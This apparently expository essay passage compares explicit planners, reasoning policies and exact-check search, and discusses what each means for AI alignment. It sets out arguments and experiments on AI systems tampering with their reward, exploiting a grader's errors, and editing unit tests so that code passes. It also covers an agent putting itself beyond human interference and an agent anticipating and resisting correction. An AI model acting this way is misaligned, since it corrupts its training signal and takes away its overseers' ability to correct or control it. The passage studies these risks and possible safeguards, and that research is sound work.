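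Zhang and colleagues say they still need to show that their method works for programming, software agents and dialogue. Wu and colleagues suggest approximate verifiers and human review for subjective tasks. Some of these areas are considerably harder than others. A software agent can run tests after every change, which gives the loop an outside signal. But if the tests are incomplete, a faulty program can pass and become a training example, and the next policy may produce more programs like it.

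When there is no answer key, a second model can sometimes check the first one's work. In *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024), one small model runs a tree search and, in most of the tests, a second one checks its reasoning. In one of these tests, the weakest model's accuracy was 27% with a majority vote over the answers from its search, and 64% with checking. Models that were already strong gained much less. As with ensembles of scorers, a second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

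DeepSeek's approach to proofs could extend to other work in which a reviewer can point to an error and someone else can confirm it, such as a false citation in a report or a security hole in a program. It is harder to apply to an essay that is accurate but dull. Two good editors may disagree about whether a paragraph is flawed, and running the same verifier 64 times only gives a more precise estimate of how that verifier tends to score the paragraph.

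## What the answer changes for AI safety

A verifier that keeps approving the same kind of bad essay wastes training compute. The same fault is more serious in an agent that acts in the world, because the agent carries out whichever plan its scorer rates highest. Which design prevails therefore matters to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

An explicit planner chooses the plan p with the largest score S(p), so a high score is its goal by construction, and replacing the scorer changes its behavior at once. A policy trained by outcome RL has no explicit step that maximizes a score. Training used the reward to adjust the network's weights, and a developer can delete the reward function afterwards without changing the policy's behavior. The policy's goals, if it has any, depend on what the network learned during training.

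### Does training on reward make reward the goal?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that it generally doesn't. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In the simplest case, the expected push towards an action a is proportional to

π(a) · (r(a) − r̄),

where π(a) is the probability that the policy takes the action, r(a) is the reward for it and r̄ is the average reward.

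Suppose a cleaning robot puts trash away half the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise does nothing, for a reward of 0. It also has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the button that issues its rewards, for a reward of 100. Training's push towards putting trash away is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and its push towards pressing the button is about 0.0000001. The robot will therefore develop habits of finding and moving trash long before it develops any tendency to press the button. A planner whose world model predicts what the button does would compare 100 with 1 and press it on the first day.

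According to some theorems, reinforcement learning eventually finds the behavior with the most reward if the agent keeps trying every action, but a real robot won't do that. Turner adds that a capable agent that already values clean rooms would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the agent to value something else.

People disagree about how far this extends beyond policy gradients. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Turner accepts that an idealized agent built to maximize reward would do so. He doesn't expect it from MCTS with a network rating the positions, and guesses that it depends on how much of an agent's computation is search at run time. If he's right, whether reward is an agent's target depends on the amount of search as well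 as on the agent's design.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments, that an agent would form its values before it knew what reward was. A language model learns about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen existing thoughts about reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. That prediction would be wrong if an ordinarily trained system both interfered with its reward signal and chose a higher reward over finishing the task in more than 70% of its choices across varied tasks.

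Reports that language models "hack" their rewards don't settle this. A model that writes the expected test outputs into its program, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to pass the tests. It could do this without caring about the reward that follows. Anthropic ran a more direct test by training a model on a series of tasks that led up to a chance to edit its own reward function. The model edited the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This fits Turner's prediction, but a model could also value reward and not want to edit anything. Nobody has a reliable way to tell from a model's behavior why it chose an action.

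### Looking for the grader's mistakes

Turner's other argument is about agents that people deliberately build to maximize a rating. In many alignment proposals, one part of the system proposes plans and a "grader" rates them. Suppose the intended goal is to produce diamonds and the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will yield. If the proposing part is designed only to maximize the estimate, a plan that gets a high estimate by exploiting the grader's errors meets its objective as well as a plan that works, and a very capable agent may find the exploit more easily.

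Turner compares a schoolchild who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. The second child gains from any trick that would mislead her, and making her a better judge doesn't remove that incentive. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that holds up against a proposer of similar intelligence, and he expects the same even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He recommends giving up designs that need such a grader.

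Turner doesn't object to every use of scores. A person who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best isn't searching for plans that their gut overrates. A planner that samples 16 ordinary plans from a policy is closer to this person than to the second child, while a planner that searches every possible plan is at the other extreme. Turner also expects little trouble when there are only a few possible actions.

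The measured failures of learned scorers under intensive search support the mechanical part of this argument. The robot planner that never opened the drawer exploited its scorer's mistakes without intending to mislead anyone. No experiment has compared a superhuman version of Turner's two children, and his account of how the first one would think is, as he says, speculative. It's also unclear how to train an agent to care about diamonds directly. If a task is so new that there is nobody to imitate and no simulator to practice in, optimizing against a learned estimate of success may be the only way to make progress.

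The estimate can be wrong before any search begins. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they consider useful for getting it. For example, people may rate a business plan more highly if it builds up cash, because cash is usually useful. A planner that maximizes the score from a model trained on those ratings could keep hoarding cash after the cash was no longer useful.

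### An agent that works out where its reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from a reward signal would have reason to take control of that signal.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far: the reward is the number on the box, or the reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward becomes 1, which refutes the hypothesis about the box.

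Whether the test is worthwhile depends on numbers that a designer can influence. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, running the test loses the agent 1 unit of reward, and controlling the camera would raise the reward from 0.6 to 1 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4, which is more than the 1 unit lost, so the agent should run the test. Over ten steps, the expected gain is only 0.04, so the agent should not run it.

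An agent that had learned to cover the camera with paper could still lose its reward if people removed the paper. Cohen argues that it would therefore get the most reward by putting itself beyond human interference. No amount of protection would be enough, on this argument, because cutting the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million still raises the expected total. The argument depends on six assumptions, each of which can fail.

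| Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A policy for a narrow task may need no such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognizes when information is worth having | Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent for which this is false |
| It doesn't consider the camera hypothesis vastly less likely than the box hypothesis | For a chess program, "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a story about a computer on Earth that evaluates the game |
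| Testing the hypotheses costs little | An agent may care only about its next few rewards, and chess moves offer hardly any way to run a test |
| Its actions are rich enough to make a takeover possible, and it can discover how | An agent might only display text to an operator who is sealed in with it until the episode ends |
| It beats weaker opponents in a contest that it can win | People might have other advanced AI systems on their side |

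Cohen doesn't expect the other AI systems to help. If they also learn from reward signals, the strongest agent can offer them permanent maximum reward in return for staying out of the way. This argument requires the first four assumptions to hold for those systems too. The offer would appeal to them because they may be unable to take control of their own rewards without help.

None of the planners described so far meets all six assumptions. V-JEPA 2's robot arm works towards a fixed goal image and receives no reward, and KataGo can only place stones. The argument is about future agents with long horizons and wide freedom of action. It rests on reasoning about an idealized agent rather than on experiments.

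Cohen and Turner disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cohen would say a chess program is convinced that reward comes only from winning, while Turner would say it simply plays to win, and Cohen accepts that these amount to the same thing. Cohen's main reply is that a general agent has to keep learning new goals. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it could interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without in some sense trying to. Turner's case is stronger for a policy that finished learning its goals in training, and Cohen's is stronger for one that has to keep finding out what people want.

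Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe one partial remedy in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. In "current-RF optimization", the agent rates every future with the reward function it has now. Suppose the cleaning robot considers rewriting its reward function to output 100 forever. An ordinary reward maximizer would count the 100s as reward. The current function gives 0 to a future in which the trash stays on the floor, so a robot that plans with it has no reason to make the change. This removes the incentive to edit the function but doesn't correct mistakes in it, and the robot could still gain by feeding the function false inputs, as with the paper in front of the camera.

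Cohen and colleagues also discuss myopia, imitation learning and risk aversion, and have concerns about each. In the interview, Cohen says he would prefer developers to stick with imitation learning.

### Byrnes on planners with a learned value function

Steven Byrnes works on the alignment of agents that combine reinforcement learning with planning, as he believes the human brain does. In *“The Era of Experience” Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents may well be the future of powerful AI, but rejects their sketch of how to control them, in which a neural network turns a user's request into a reward. For the request "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward.

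Byrnes expects two kinds of failure. The reward may favor something nobody wanted, such as strapping the user's step counter to a paint shaker. The other kind arises because planners usually use a learned value function instead of the reward itself. Training pulls the value function towards the reward in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones, where the two can differ. His example is a person who has never taken an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding to the brain, but the person avoids it because of their learned values.

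An explicit planner chooses plans that its learned value function rates highly, so it does not necessarily pursue its reward. Reward can correct the value function after the agent carries out a bad plan, but that is too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or to edit the reward function.

In an earlier essay, *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2023), Byrnes applies the same reasoning to LeCun's architecture, whose intrinsic cost may include drives such as pleasure at human joy. Byrnes supposes that people label video frames for joy and pain, and that engineers train a network on the labels and freeze it. The planner can then exploit two learned networks, this one and the critic that predicts its future output. For instance, a video with certain odd textures might score higher than any happy person.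 Freezing the network stops the agent from rewriting it but also preserves its mistakes. In reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture that might meet these objections.

Developers today fix such problems by switching the agent off, adjusting the reward and training again. Byrnes argues that this stops working once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prepare for it, so success with weaker agents would give little warning of this. He worries less about language models, whose habits come mostly from imitating people, though he sees a small but growing amount of bad behavior as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in their training. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects the older problems to return in full because programmers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language.

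That last point may be too pessimistic, since a language model can already act as a scorer and take instructions in plain English, but it would still be a learned scorer with errors that a planner could exploit. Byrnes also predicts that such a planner would almost certainly only pretend to be kind. He bases this on an analogy with people who lack social instincts, and nobody has built an agent capable enough to test the prediction. He thinks a solution probably exists, since most people do care about others, but says he has no good plan yet.

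### Could explicit search be the safer design?

Engineers can work directly on the separate scorer that worries Turner and Byrnes. They can test it on thousands of plans before the agent executes any, replace it without retraining the policy, or subtract a penalty for uncertainty from its scores. They can also record which plans the search considered and rejected. By contrast, if a reasoning policy has learned a bad goal, nobody knows which of its billions of weights to change.

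Designers can also limit how strongly an agent searches. Cohen and colleagues discuss quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the top-rated share of the actions that an ordinary policy would take. Suppose the policy does something disastrous once in a million decisions. Choosing at random from its top-rated 1% raises that risk to at most one in 10,000, even if the scorer puts every disaster in the top 1%. Always choosing the highest-scoring action could make disaster certain. The guarantee weakens over a long task, since 10,000 such decisions could bring the risk of at least one disaster to 63%, compared with 1% for the policy alone. In simulation, measuring the scorer's reliability and adjusting the search to match kept robots from failing, though it somewhat reduced their performance.

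*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* makes a related case for systems that call a language model repeatedly and keep their goals and plans as readable text. Like the planner, such a system has the advantage of a goal that people can find and edit. But the text is informative only if it actually determines the system's actions.

The main objection is that a separate scorer is still a neural network. Engineers can read a score such as 0.93, but not the reason for it, and the futures it rates may be lists of numbers that don't correspond to any picture. Replacing the scorer may also be harder than it sounds, because *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* predicts that parts from different systems will work less well together than parts that developed together.

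Reducing the external search may also leave much of the planning in place. Leela's policy network looks several moves ahead in a single pass. There is also a mathematical proof that any agent that reliably achieves a wide range of simple goals must have learned an approximate model of its world, which someone could recover from its policy alone. A capable policy may therefore plan through an internal search that has no setting to reduce it.

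Competition also discourages caution. A company that limits its search gives up performance on every task where more search would have helped, while the harm from searching too hard may be rare and difficult to detect in tests. Better scorers increase the pressure by making larger searches worthwhile. This is an economic argument rather than a measured effect, but the gains from search in Go show how much performance a developer might give up.

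The comparison below marks what each claim rests on.

| | Explicit planner with a learned scorer | Reasoning policy | Guided search with an exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can inspect | Plans, scores and search settings, but not the reasons for a score | The written reasoning, but no separate objective | The written specification and every accepted result |
| What search or training can exploit | Errors in the scorer and the world model (experiment); the source of the reward (argument) | Flaws in the training reward (experiment); whether the policy comes to value reward itself is open | Anything the specification leaves out (experience with AlphaEvolve); the check, if the agent can alter it (argument) |
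| What happens as compute grows | True results can rise and then fall (experiment); a capable agent may resist correction (argument) | More training can strengthen reward hacking (experiment); longer reasoning may allow more hidden planning (argument) | The search finds more valid results (experiment), and none is invalid if the checker is sound (proof) |

The exact check looks best in this table partly because of where people have used it. A badly chosen tactic in AlphaProof has no effect on anything outside Lean. A programming agent has more freedom. Byrnes mentions a setup in which an agent earned points for code that passed its unit tests and could also get those points by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "true". A check is useful as a safeguard only if it runs where the agent can't edit it.
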